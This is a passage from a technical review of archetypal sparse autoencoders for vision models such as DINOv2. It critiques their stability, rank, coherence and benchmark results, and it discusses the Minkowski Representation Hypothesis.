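The strict A-SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than a TopK SAE. As Fel and colleagues increased the relaxation $\delta$, the maximum length of each atom's shift, reconstruction improved until it was comparable to the TopK baseline, and stability remained high. They say in their blog post that even a small relaxation is enough.

They attribute the loss to the extreme points that centroids miss, and the shift lets an atom recover some of those directions. The shift also makes training easier because it has one free number for each dimension. The strict A-SAE has to change many mixing weights together, while keeping them non-negative, to move an atom slightly in a useful direction. An RA-SAE atom can in effect move freely within a ball of radius $\delta$, and the mixing weights set the ball's center.

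As $\delta$ grows, the ball eventually stops constraining the atoms, and the model becomes an ordinary SAE initialized from k-means centroids. The experiment is also a weak test of what causes the stability. If the hull constraint were the cause, loosening it should make the runs disagree more. The high stability could mean that the values of $\delta$ were too small to have an effect, or that something other than the hull makes the runs agree. Brzozowski and Chung later removed the constraint in their ablation.

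The shifts probably aren't the main source of the remaining disagreement. If two runs ended with identical mixing weights and differed only in their shifts, two versions of an atom whose mixture has length $\ell$ could differ by an angle of at most $2\arcsin(\delta/\ell)$. For $\delta = 1$ and $\ell = 20$, this is 5.7 degrees, or a cosine of 0.995. A cosine of 0.927 corresponds to 22 degrees, which the shifts alone could produce only for mixtures shorter than about $5\delta$. The paper doesn't give the mixture lengths or the value of $\delta$ used for the table. But if the mixtures were roughly as long as a typical activation, the runs must also have ended with different mixing weights, and so with different points inside the hull.

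### Stable rank and the common direction

Fel and colleagues also measured how organized the dictionaries are. They argue that, among dictionaries with similar reconstruction, a more structured one is preferable because it may reveal broader concepts that combine several atoms. Their main evidence is the RA-SAE's low stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank}(D) = \frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\|D\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $D$. Its square is the largest value that $\sum_j (D_j \cdot v)^2$ can take for any vector $v$ of length one. If all $m$ atoms have length one, the numerator is $m$ and each product $D_j \cdot v$ is a cosine, so

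$$\frac{1}{\text{stable rank}(D)} = \max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos^2(D_j, v).$$

The inverse of the stable rank is therefore the average squared cosine between the atoms and the one direction that fits them best. The root-mean-square cosine is $\sqrt{1/5.89} \approx 0.41$ for the RA-SAE and $\sqrt{1/141.6} \approx 0.08$ for the TopK SAE, which is not much more than the 0.06 expected from 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions.

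The RA-SAE dictionary has far more than six underlying dimensions, despite its stable rank of 5.89. Its effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of all the singular values, is 310, compared with 372 for the TopK SAE. The two measures are compatible because a single direction shared by the atoms can greatly lower the stable rank while barely changing the effective rank. For example, giving each of 2,000 random atoms a cosine of 0.41 with the same vector reduces the stable rank from about 290 to about 6, but reduces the effective rank by only a few percent.

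The low stable rank thus shows that the atoms share a strong common component, not that they form families or hierarchies. That component may come directly from the data. Uncentered DINOv2 centroids have a cosine of about 0.55 with their common direction, so if the published runs skipped centering, atoms built from centroids would have this component before any training. If the runs did center the activations, the mean can't be the cause, but one dominant axis of variation could have the same effect. Comparing the trained dictionary with 2,000 untrained centroids would show how much of the structure training added.

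Two further measures depend on which atoms fire together, and both are weaker evidence than they seem. One of them, negative interference, is high when atoms that often fire together point in opposing directions. It is 0.012 for the RA-SAE and 135.7 for the TopK SAE. But atoms that all lean toward one direction rarely have negative cosines with each other, so a low value partly repeats what the stable rank shows.

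The other measure, connectivity, is 0.159 for the RA-SAE and 0.002 for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues take a higher value to mean that the atoms can combine in more ways, but their formula is one minus the share of atom pairs that ever fire together, so a higher value means fewer combinations. The reported values fit the formula. A single token with 200 active atoms accounts for 1% of all pairs, so 0.002 can't be the share that fire together. About 16% of the RA-SAE's pairs never fire together, compared with 0.2% for the TopK SAE. Some of this separation could be useful structure, since atoms for unrelated concepts might never fire together in a good dictionary.

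The best evidence for meaningful structure is qualitative. In a 16,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found groups of neighboring atoms with related meanings. One group covers hand positions, from hands in pockets to hands resting on another person. Another responds to the lower parts of birds, zebras, cats and airplanes. On rabbit images, the RA-SAE's top concepts separate ears, face, body and paws more cleanly than a TopK SAE's do. These are selected examples, so they show that such structure exists but not how common it is.

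### Near-duplicates and the stability score

Coherence is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two atoms in the same dictionary. The RA-SAE's value of 0.973 means at least two of its atoms are about 13 degrees apart. The closest pair in the TopK dictionary has a cosine of 0.728. Among 2,000 random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.2.

In their appendix, Fel and colleagues describe high coherence as a sign of redundancy that makes a dictionary less efficient. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of vision SAEs, uses the measure and interprets it the same way. By this standard the RA-SAE is worse than all three ordinary SAEs, although Fel and colleagues credit it with better structure in the main text, based on the ranks.

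Coherence has its own weakness, because it depends only on the most similar pair of atoms out of about two million pairs. A dictionary with a single accidental duplicate can have the same coherence as one made almost entirely of duplicates. A count of the atoms that have a close neighbor would be more informative. Fel and colleagues report low correlations between atoms in another archetypal dictionary on DINOv2, which is some evidence against widespread duplication.

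The count matters because duplicates can raise the stability score. Suppose a method's dictionary has 100 atoms, and every run finds the same 50 features. If the other 50 atoms are features that don't recur, with a matched cosine of 0.1, the stability is 0.55. If they are second copies of the 50 recurring features, the stability is 1, even though no run has found any more features.

In practice, near-duplicate atoms can raise the measured agreement between runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder with a separate optimization of the codes for each input. They trained dictionaries of 12,288 atoms on CLIP, an image model that learns from captions. One version of their method reached an average matched cosine of 0.85 across seeds, but 5,564 of its atoms were near-duplicates. Adding a penalty on similar atoms that fire together reduced the duplicates to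 one and the score to 0.78. Removing the duplicates from the first version also lowered its score. On Pythia 160M, a language model, the penalty eliminated 3,191 duplicates but lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.81, so the effect varies a lot.

In the same study, Choi and colleagues created synthetic data from known atoms in 16 settings, which varied the number of atoms and how unevenly they were used. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms. This is a good reason to take stability seriously, because it shows that dictionaries that agree tend to be more accurate, at least when the runs start from different random seeds and the data are sparse sums.

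### A baseline for chance agreement

Two unrelated dictionaries have a stability score above 0, partly because the matching pairs atoms that are similar by chance. With 2,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions, an atom's best match has a cosine of about 0.12. Any direction that the dictionaries have in common also raises the score. If atoms have a typical cosine of 0.41 with the same vector and are otherwise random, two unrelated atoms have an average cosine of $0.41^2 \approx 0.17$.

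Together, these effects give a floor of about 0.27 for the RA-SAE and 0.13 for the TopK SAE. Rescaling the scores so that the floor becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1 gives

$$\frac{0.927 - 0.27}{1 - 0.27} \approx 0.90, \qquad \frac{0.542 - 0.13}{1 - 0.13} \approx 0.47.$$

The RA-SAE's advantage is almost as large after this correction, so a common direction alone can't explain its stability. The true floors are probably higher, because real atoms cluster in some regions, which makes chance matches closer.

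A more realistic baseline would compare two untrained dictionaries, each made of 2,000 centroids drawn at random from the 32,000 used as anchor points. The matched cosine between them would show how much agreement comes from sampling the same data alone. If the runs share both $C$ and the identity initialization, the baseline should be stricter, because their stability is exactly 1 before training and training lowers it to 0.927.

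### What equal R² establishes

Even random or nearly random atoms can reconstruct activations fairly well, so a high R² does not reliably rule out a dictionary that is stable only because it ignores the data.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoders could learn little or nothing. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active codes per token. In the frozen version, the atoms are fixed random directions, and only the encoder and biases are trained. In the soft-frozen version, the atoms can move but must keep a minimum cosine similarity with their random starting directions.

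They also tested whether the codes were useful. Probing measures how well a single atom's code predicts a labeled property of a text, such as its sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether replacing some codes can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

The last column in the table gives the lowest possible stability for two runs that start from the same random dictionary. These values are calculated, not measured in the paper's experiments. If both versions of an atom have a cosine of at least $\tau$ with the same starting direction, their cosine with each other is at least $2\tau^2 - 1$.

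| Decoder | R² | Probing | Causal editing | Minimum stability with a shared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | None |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.28 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 | 0.62 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 | 0.80 |
| Frozen, random directions that follow the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 1 |
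| Frozen, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 | 1 |

With a minimum cosine of 0.95, an SAE still explains 69% of the variance, and two such runs with the same start would have a stability of at least 0.80 whatever the data. Two runs can therefore have a high stability score and a respectable R² even if neither has found the network's features. Automatic descriptions don't reveal the problem either, since they predicted when atoms fire about as accurately for a soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for a fully trained one (0.90).

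Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But their soft-frozen atoms are less random than the name suggests. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting direction. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with a given feature, so training can move the atoms much closer to useful features. This objection doesn't apply to the fully frozen decoders, but their R² is much lower. R² does distinguish learned dictionaries from frozen ones, and the difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons they tested.

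Their synthetic experiment is more relevant to the RA-SAE because the SAEs in it had equal R². They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, of which a few were common and most were rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rare features contribute little to the total variance, so an SAE can miss most of them without a visible loss in R².

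The near-tie between 0.893 and 0.895 on DINOv2 shows that the RA-SAE's stability didn't come with worse reconstruction, as it did for the NMF methods. The two dictionaries could still contain largely different features, and the RA-SAE could cover common patterns well and rare ones poorly. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because the RA-SAE relies on centroids from k-means, which favors common patterns. Finding out which features a dictionary contains requires tests with known answers, such as the class directions and composite images that Fel and colleagues used in their other experiments.

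## 2025 results: recovering known directions and known objects

Fel and colleagues built two benchmarks to check dictionaries against known answers. One compares atoms with the weights of an image classifier, and the other uses very small SAEs trained on collages of known objects. Archetypal SAEs beat ordinary ones on both, usually by a wide margin, but it's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the hull constraint.

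### Matching a classifier's directions

The last layer of an image classifier holds one weight vector per class. To score an image for "goldfish", the classifier takes the inner product of the image's final activation with the goldfish vector. These vectors are therefore directions that affect the network's output. Fel and colleagues find the atom closest to each class vector $v_i$ and average the cosines over all $c$ classes:

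$$\text{Plausibility} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \max_j\, \cos(v_i, D_j).$$

They scored dictionaries of seven sizes on ConvNeXt, ResNet50 and ViT. The table shows four of the sizes.

| Model | SAE | 512 atoms | 1,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| | A-SAE | 0.217 | 0.305 | 0.389 | 0.400 |
| | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.117 | 0.148 | 0.312 | 0.558 |
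| ResNet50 | TopK | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.320 | 0.313 |
| | A-SAE | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.613 |
| | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| ViT | TopK | 0.132 | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.294 |
| | A-SAE | 0.208 | 0.246 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.150 | 0.212 | 0.362 | 0.501 |

The strict A-SAE beats TopK in every comparison. The relaxed version usually does too, but on ConvNeXt it does worse than TopK at 512 and 1,000 atoms when δ is 0.1 or 1. Loosening the constraint has no consistent effect. With 32,000 atoms on ConvNeXt, the scores for δ = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are 0.40, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.56. Fel and colleagues don't explain the dip at δ = 0.1.

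TopK's results on ConvNeXt are also strange. Its score stays above chance but does not improve when the dictionary grows from 512 atoms to 32,000. A larger dictionary should normally contain a closer best match. Even for random directions in ConvNeXt's 2,048 dimensions, the expected score rises from about 0.07 to 0.09.

An SAE can score low even if it has captured what the classifier uses, because SAEs are supposed to split activations into parts. The goldfish vector, for example, might be a sum of atoms for fins, scales and the color orange. If a class vector is an equal mixture of 35 perpendicular atoms, its best cosine with any one of them is $1/\sqrt{35} \approx 0.17$, which is TopK's score on ConvNeXt. Measuring how well a few atoms can jointly rebuild each class vector would show whether TopK had split the classes or missed them.

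### Why atoms built from data score well

The classifier's weight vectors are themselves combinations of activations. Suppose a classifier trains with the usual cross-entropy loss and a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k\|^2$ on each class vector. Let $h_t$ be the final activation for image $t$, $p_{tk}$ the probability the classifier gives to class $k$, and $y_{tk}$ equal to 1 if the image belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. At the end of training, when the gradient is zero,

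$$\lambda v_k = \sum_t (y_{tk} - p_{tk})\,h_t.$$

Images of class $k$ have positive coefficients and all other images have negative ones, so each class vector is roughly an average of its own class's activations minus an average of the rest. An archetypal atom can represent the first average, and centering the data supplies the subtracted one.

Measurements on trained networks agree with this. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of classifier on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the training error was nearly zero. The activations of each class converged toward the class mean. After centering, the class means also became increasingly aligned with the classifier's weight vectors.

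In a fully collapsed network, 1,000 centered class means would score close to 1 on plausibility without any SAE training. Each is a weighted average of activations, so a strict archetypal dictionary could contain all of them. The match would be worse without centering. For example, if the overall mean made up 30% of a class mean's squared length, the cosine would drop to $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$.

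Real classifiers rarely reach complete neural collapse, but their activations begin to align with the class weight vectors well before then. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) found that centered activations in off-the-shelf classifiers tend to cluster near the weight vector of the predicted class. The clustering was weaker in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

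Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that networks trained with SGD or Adam collapse, while those trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, don't. The AdamW networks still showed considerable alignment, so data-based atoms may still have an advantage in ConvNeXt, whose original recipe uses AdamW. For a small ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, the final distance between the normalized matrices of class means and weights was 0.35 with SGD and 0.78 with AdamW. These distances correspond to overall cosines of about 0.94 and 0.70, because a distance of $q$ between two matrices of length one means a cosine of $1 - q^2/2$.

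Archetypal SAEs therefore start with an advantage on this benchmark. Their atoms are initialized at k-means centroids, and if activations cluster by class, many centroids will lie near class means. The 32,000-atom dictionaries have as many atoms as the main setup has centroids, so the untrained centroids could account for most of A-SAE's 0.400 on ConvNeXt. Fel and colleagues don't report the untrained centroids' score, which is the most important baseline for this benchmark.

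Some results suggest that training can even reduce the alignment. With 512 atoms, giving them more freedom lowers the score from 0.217 to 0.117 on ConvNeXt and from 0.208 to 0.150 on ViT. A small dictionary probably reconstructs activations best with directions that many classes share, so freer atoms move away from individual classes.

With 32,000 atoms, by contrast, relaxing the constraint raises ConvNeXt's score from 0.400 to 0.558, equivalent to reducing the typical angle from about 66 to 56 degrees. The centroids alone can't explain that gain. The shifts may subtract what the classes have in common, which is the negative part of the formula for $v_k$. A shift of length 1 can turn an atom by 10 degrees only if its mixture is shorter than about 5.8, so the shifts could have produced the gain alone only if the mixtures were fairly short.

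ResNet50's scores need another explanation. In a collapsed network, the 1,000 class vectors are nearly perpendicular. A 512-atom dictionary that matched 512 of them perfectly and ignored the rest would score about 0.51, and no 512-atom dictionary could score much above 0.71. The score should therefore climb steeply once there is an atom for every class, but A-SAE's score rises by less than 0.01 between 512 and 1,000 atoms, and by only about 0.02 up to 32,000.

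A direction common to all the class vectors would produce this pattern, because a single atom could match every class moderately well. With the loss above, the class vectors sum to zero, which rules out such a direction if they have similar lengths, but some ResNet50 training recipes use a different loss. Scoring the mean activation as a one-atom dictionary would test for a common direction. A high score would mean that the benchmark is a poor measure of how well a dictionary recovers individual classes in ResNet50.

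### Four objects in a collage

The second benchmark, which Fel and colleagues call soft identifiability, tests whether an SAE can separate objects that appear together. They used the image generator Midjourney to make twelve sets of objects, including gems, cocktails, flowers and watches. Each set has 9 to 20 objects, and each image is a collage of four different ones. They used 2,000 training images and 2,000 test images for each set.

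A pretrained vision model turns each collage into one pooled activation, and an SAE trains on these. Its dictionary has exactly as many atoms as the set has objects. For each object, such as a ruby, Fel and colleagues look for the atom and threshold that best predict whether the object is in the image:

$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{i,\,\lambda}\ P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big),$$

where $y_j$ records whether object $j$ is present. The final score is the average over objects.

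This score has a high floor. Each image contains four of the $c$ objects, so a detector that always answers "absent" is right in a fraction $1 - 4/c$ of cases, which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. Every method can score at least this much, because the candidate thresholds include the highest value that a code reaches, and at that threshold the detector always answers "absent".

Fel and colleagues don't list the number of objects in each set. The lowest scores in the twelve sets are near 0.61, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.81. These would fit sets of 9, 12, 16 and 20 objects, which have floors of 0.56, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. If those sizes are right, the average floor is 0.74. The last column of the table rescales the DINOv2 results so that the floor is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1.

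| Method | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.765 | 0.10 |
| K-means | 0.768 | 0.11 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.28 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.35 |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 0.79 |
| A-SAE | 0.948 | 0.80 |

The rescaled value is the share of the objects present that the detectors would find if they never gave a false alarm, which is 80% for A-SAE and 28% for TopK. The floor therefore makes A-SAE's advantage look smaller than it is. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues say standard SAEs do "a decent job" on this test, which seems generous.

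The floor also distorts comparisons between sets. TopK scores 0.850 on gems and 0.773 on flowers, but the floor is higher for gems because there seem to be 20 gems and only 9 flowers. After rescaling to account for the floor, its scores are 0.25 on gems and 0.49 on flowers, so it did much better on flowers.

Archetypal SAEs do similarly well on the other three vision models, with accuracies of about 0.96, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for TopK. The strict version scores slightly higher than the relaxed one on all four models.

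### Is the hull responsible for the collage result?

If pooling blends the objects evenly, a collage's activation is roughly the average of four object vectors $u_j$. (This is an approximation, since the model can also combine information across different parts of the image.) The average of all collages that contain object $j$ then differs from the average of all collages by

$$\frac{c-4}{4(c-1)}\,(u_j - \bar{u}),$$

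where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the object vectors. On centered data, an average of collages can therefore point exactly along what distinguishes one object from the others. With 16 objects the factor is 0.2, so the atom is short, but larger codes can compensate. Without centering, the same average still includes the other 15 objects, and if all the object vectors are perpendicular and equally long, its cosine with $u_j$ is 0.79.

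The convex hull therefore contains good atoms, but restricting atoms to weighted averages of data points is not enough to recover the objects. Convex NMF has the same restriction and scores barely above the floor.

K-means also does badly, but for a different reason. It assigns each image to only one cluster, so it can't flag four objects at once. With clusters of equal size, its score couldn't exceed $1 - 3/c$, or about 0.80 averaged over the sets. Its low score therefore doesn't show that centroids are poor starting atoms for an SAE.

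A-SAE has a sparse encoder, builds its atoms from data, and starts training from data points. TopK also has a sparse encoder, but it starts from random atoms and has only 2,000 training images, so a poor start could explain some of its deficit. Training a TopK SAE from the A-SAE's starting atoms would separate the effect of initialization from that of the hull constraint. Brzozowski and Chung used this kind of control to study stability, but they didn't rerun either benchmark, and they leave open whether the constraint has other benefits.

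### From 20 atoms to thousands

The collages are far simpler than the data researchers normally use SAEs on. At most 20 objects share a space of hundreds of dimensions, so each could have a direction almost perpendicular to the rest. A full-size dictionary has several times more atoms than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. The collage SAEs also have the right number of atoms, and nobody knows that number for a real network. An SAE with too few atoms has to merge or omit features, and one with too many can split a feature into several.

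Pooling removes another difficulty. Each collage gives one activation that summarizes the whole image, whereas the large vision SAEs train on individual patches.

The anchor points are also less of a limitation here, because 2,000 training activations are few enough to use without compressing them into centroids. The method may do worse when its anchor points are averages of thousands of activations.

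*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that the usual synthetic tests of SAEs are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. Its benchmark generates activations from known features with correlations and hierarchies. The paper treats this benchmark as a minimum standard, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model. By that reasoning, a good result on collages is weaker evidence about an SAE design than a bad result would be.

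TopK did poorly on collages but was the best of the four designs in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, so even a bad result on one test with known answers may not carry over to another.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used a version of this benchmark with 16,384 features. Some features can be active only when a parent feature is, and a few are much more common than the rest. The SAEs had 4,096 atoms, too few for each feature to have its own. Chanin measured how well the atoms matched the true directions and used F1, which combines precision and recall, to measure whether they fired at the right times. A detector that always outputs "absent" has an F1 of 0, so F1 avoids the problem with the collage score.

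Chanin also included SAEs with random weights or shuffled decoders as controls, and checked whether scores improved during training. Two established benchmarks for language-model SAEs failed because, at some settings, their scores got worse as training went on. The audit didn't cover plausibility or the collage test, but the same checks would be useful for both, especially plausibility, which might be highest before training.

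Larger collage experiments are feasible. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trained TopK, JumpReLU and standard SAEs on 2,000 collages and tested TopK with 100 to 2,000 concepts. Testing archetypal SAEs at this scale would show how they handle rare features.

### Dog shadows, barbers and petal edges

Fel and colleagues also looked for unexpected concepts among the 16,000 atoms of an RA-SAE trained on DINOv2. One atom responds to patches showing dogs' shadows. Another responds to barbers but not to their clients, and a third to the edges of flower petals. In their blog post, they describe groups of atoms for positions such as "left of" and "right of".

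These examples suggest that DINOv2 represents more than object categories. A barber and a client often appear in the same picture, so an atom that responds only to the barber can't simply be detecting a barbershop. But it might be detecting something narrower than the profession, such as a standing person with raised arms or a hand holding scissors. Pictures of hairdressers, surgeons and resting barbers would help distinguish these possibilities.

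The images that activate an atom most strongly can be misleading because they leave out its weaker responses. The shadow atom, for example, may also respond to cat shadows or dark patches of grass. To justify the label, researchers would need to know how often the atom fires on dog shadows and how often on anything else. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may use shadows to judge depth. Testing this would require changing the atom's code and checking whether the model's depth estimates change.

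The examples don't show that the hull constraint was necessary to find concepts such as dog shadows or barbers. Apart from the comparison on rabbit images, Fel and colleagues don't report whether a TopK SAE finds similar concepts. A fair comparison would draw atoms at random from both dictionaries and have people label them without knowing which SAE they came from.

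## From late 2025: archetypal dictionaries in use

In October 2025, eight months after the archetypal SAE appeared, several of its developers used an archetypal dictionary to study DINOv2 in detail. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms and examined which ones different visual tasks depend on. Their findings made them doubt that directions are the right units for describing the model.

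### The dictionary

Fel, Wang and colleagues used a version of DINOv2 that turns an image into 261 tokens: 256 patches, one classification token that summarizes the image, and four extra register tokens that don't correspond to any patch. They ran k-means on activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images and kept 128,000 centroids as anchor points, four times as many as in the original experiments. The mixing weights therefore have 4.1 billion entries, 167 times as many as an ordinary decoder of this size. The encoder keeps an average of eight codes per token, and R² is above 0.88.

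The paper appears to use the strict hull constraint, since it describes no shifts and gives no value of δ. It also reports no stability score and relies on the original paper for the claim that the dictionary is reproducible. But the original score of 0.927 came from a dictionary of 2,000 atoms with about 200 active per token. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on ordinary SAEs, agreement across seeds fell with larger dictionaries and rose with smaller $k$, so it's hard to guess what the score would be here.

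It is also unclear how the dictionary is initialized. According to the abstract, it starts at random and becomes more coherent during training, but the published code for the method starts every atom on a centroid. Random mixing weights wouldn't give random directions either, because they would put every atom near the mean. The paper's comparison with evenly spread random directions therefore doesn't show that training created the coherence. Measuring the dictionary's coherence before the first training step would show whether it did.

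Some pairs of atoms point in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. If two mixtures of anchor points point in exactly opposite directions, some weighted average of them is zero, so the hull contains the origin. The constraint therefore probably excluded few directions in this dictionary.

### Which atoms each task uses

To rank the atoms, Fel, Wang and colleagues used linear probes, which predict an output such as an object's class by taking the inner product of an activation with a weight vector $v$. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction $zD$ splits the prediction into one term per atom:

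$$zD \cdot v = \sum_j z_j\,(D_j \cdot v).$$

An atom's importance is its average code multiplied by $D_j \cdot v$. Classification used more of the dictionary's atoms than segmentation (marking which object each patch belongs to) or depth estimation did. The 100 most important atoms for each task were more similar to each other than randomly chosen atoms were.

For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the top three atoms included an "elsewhere" atom, which fires across the image except on the animal. When the researchers hid random parts of the image, using 8,000 masked versions for each explanation, the atom's activity depended mainly on whether the animal was visible, so these atoms aren't ordinary background detectors. They interpret this as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not in this patch.

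Sparsity may offer a simpler explanation, in which the model doesn't represent negation. Suppose an atom means "this picture contains a rabbit." On the rabbit's own patches, more specific atoms for ears and fur may already cover that information, so a sparse encoder would gain little by using the general atom there. The general atom would then fire everywhere except on the rabbit. Checking whether the raw activations on rabbit patches also lack the atom's direction would help separate the two explanations.

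For segmentation, all of the top 50 atoms fire along the boundaries of objects, for example at the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. For depth, Fel, Wang and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most important atoms responded. They found three main families:

- Atoms for perspective lines respond to warping the image and to filtering that leaves only fine detail.
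- Atoms for shadows respond mostly to a median filter, which removes soft changes in lighting.
- Atoms for changes in texture respond to both blurring and the median filter.

Many atoms had mixed responses. The shadow family fits the earlier suggestion that DINOv2 may use shadows to judge depth. But a probe shows only that depth information is available in the activations, and DINOv2 was never trained on depth estimation.

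Hundreds of atoms fire only on register tokens, and one fires only on the classification token. The register atoms seem to encode properties of the whole scene, including its lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. These labels come from looking at example images, so they are as uncertain as the labels for barbers and dog shadows. Three other atoms fire throughout the dataset and indicate whether a token is toward the left, right or bottom of the image, which conflicts with the idea that every feature is sparse.

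### From directions to regions

Within a single image, the tokens vary smoothly and occupy only a few dimensions, even after the researchers remove positional information. To explain this, they propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which is based on how attention works.

An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, computes a value vector for each token and outputs a weighted average of them. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. Multiplying by a matrix moves the corners of the hull but keeps the weights. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls, which is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each hull.

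The hypothesis applies this structure to the activations themselves. It divides a large set of archetypes $a_j$ into groups $T_i$, and each token uses a small selection $S$ of the groups:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1 \ \text{ for each } i \in S.$$

With a single group, this is archetypal analysis.

Suppose one group contains the archetypes cat, at (0, 0), and rabbit, at (4, 0), while another contains near, at (0, 0), and far, at (0, 2). Each group's hull is a line segment. A token that is 75% rabbit and halfway between near and far is

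$$(3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1).$$

All such sums fill a rectangle, 4 wide and 2 high. "Rabbit" is the region along its right side. Adding (1, 0) to the token moves it to (4, 1), which is fully rabbit, but adding more moves it outside the rectangle. If concepts were directions, there would be no such limit. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit could explain why steering a model along an SAE direction stops working when researchers add too much of it.

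An archetypal SAE doesn't separate the groups in this example. Its atoms are averages of whole activations, so each one combines an animal with a depth unless the activations are centered first.

The argument from attention doesn't establish the full hypothesis. A head's value vectors come from the tokens of the current image, so their convex hull changes from image to image, but the hypothesis assumes a fixed set of archetypes. The proof also leaves out the nonlinear layers that follow attention.

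### Why one layer is not enough

Different collections of shapes can have the same Minkowski sum. Fel, Wang and colleagues illustrate this by splitting one side of a rectangle into two shorter segments. In the example above, the cat–rabbit segment could be the sum of a segment of length 1 and another of length 3, and the activations would fill the same rectangle.

A hexagon shows that the alternatives can differ more fundamentally.

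| Shapes to add | Their corners |
|---|---|
| Two triangles | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Three segments | (0, 0) to (1, 0), (0, 0) to (0, 1), and (0, 1) to (1, 0) |

Both sums are the hexagon with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The triangles describe two properties with three extreme values each, and the segments describe three properties with two extreme values each. The activation (2, 1) is (1, 0) + (1, 1) as a sum of points from the triangles and (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) as a sum of points from the segments. The hexagon gives no reason to prefer either description.

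How often different activations occur could help distinguish the two descriptions. If tokens used only the corners, and every combination of corners were equally common, a third of them would land on the hexagon's center under the first description and a quarter under the second. But this requires an assumption about how the properties combine. The proof depends only on which activations are possible, and the researchers say that recovering the original shapes would require strong additional assumptions. They recommend using attention weights and activations from earlier layers, where the parts may still be separate.

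Even knowing each shape wouldn't fix its position. Moving cat and rabbit by (2, 0) and moving near and far by (−2, 0) leaves every sum unchanged. But "far" moves from (0, 2) to (−2, 2), which turns its direction by 45 degrees. Two runs that found these two versions would have a cosine of only 0.71 for "far," despite describing the same activations equally well. (This works only if every token uses both groups.)

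This is a problem for a method whose main claimed advantage is repeatable atoms. If several decompositions fit equally well, runs can agree because something other than fit, such as a shared starting dictionary, leads them all to the same one. The atoms could still be useful as a common reference for labels, but their repeatability wouldn't show that the model uses them.

### How strong is the evidence?

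Fel, Wang and colleagues call their evidence for the hypothesis preliminary, and two of their three tests are weaker than they look.

In the first test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighboring tokens stayed close to it. The paper presents this as support for a Minkowski sum. But a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result could still fit the hypothesis if different tokens use different groups, because the activations would then form a union of smaller sums, which need not be convex. The paths through neighbors are uninformative, since they pass through real tokens and would stay close to data of almost any shape.

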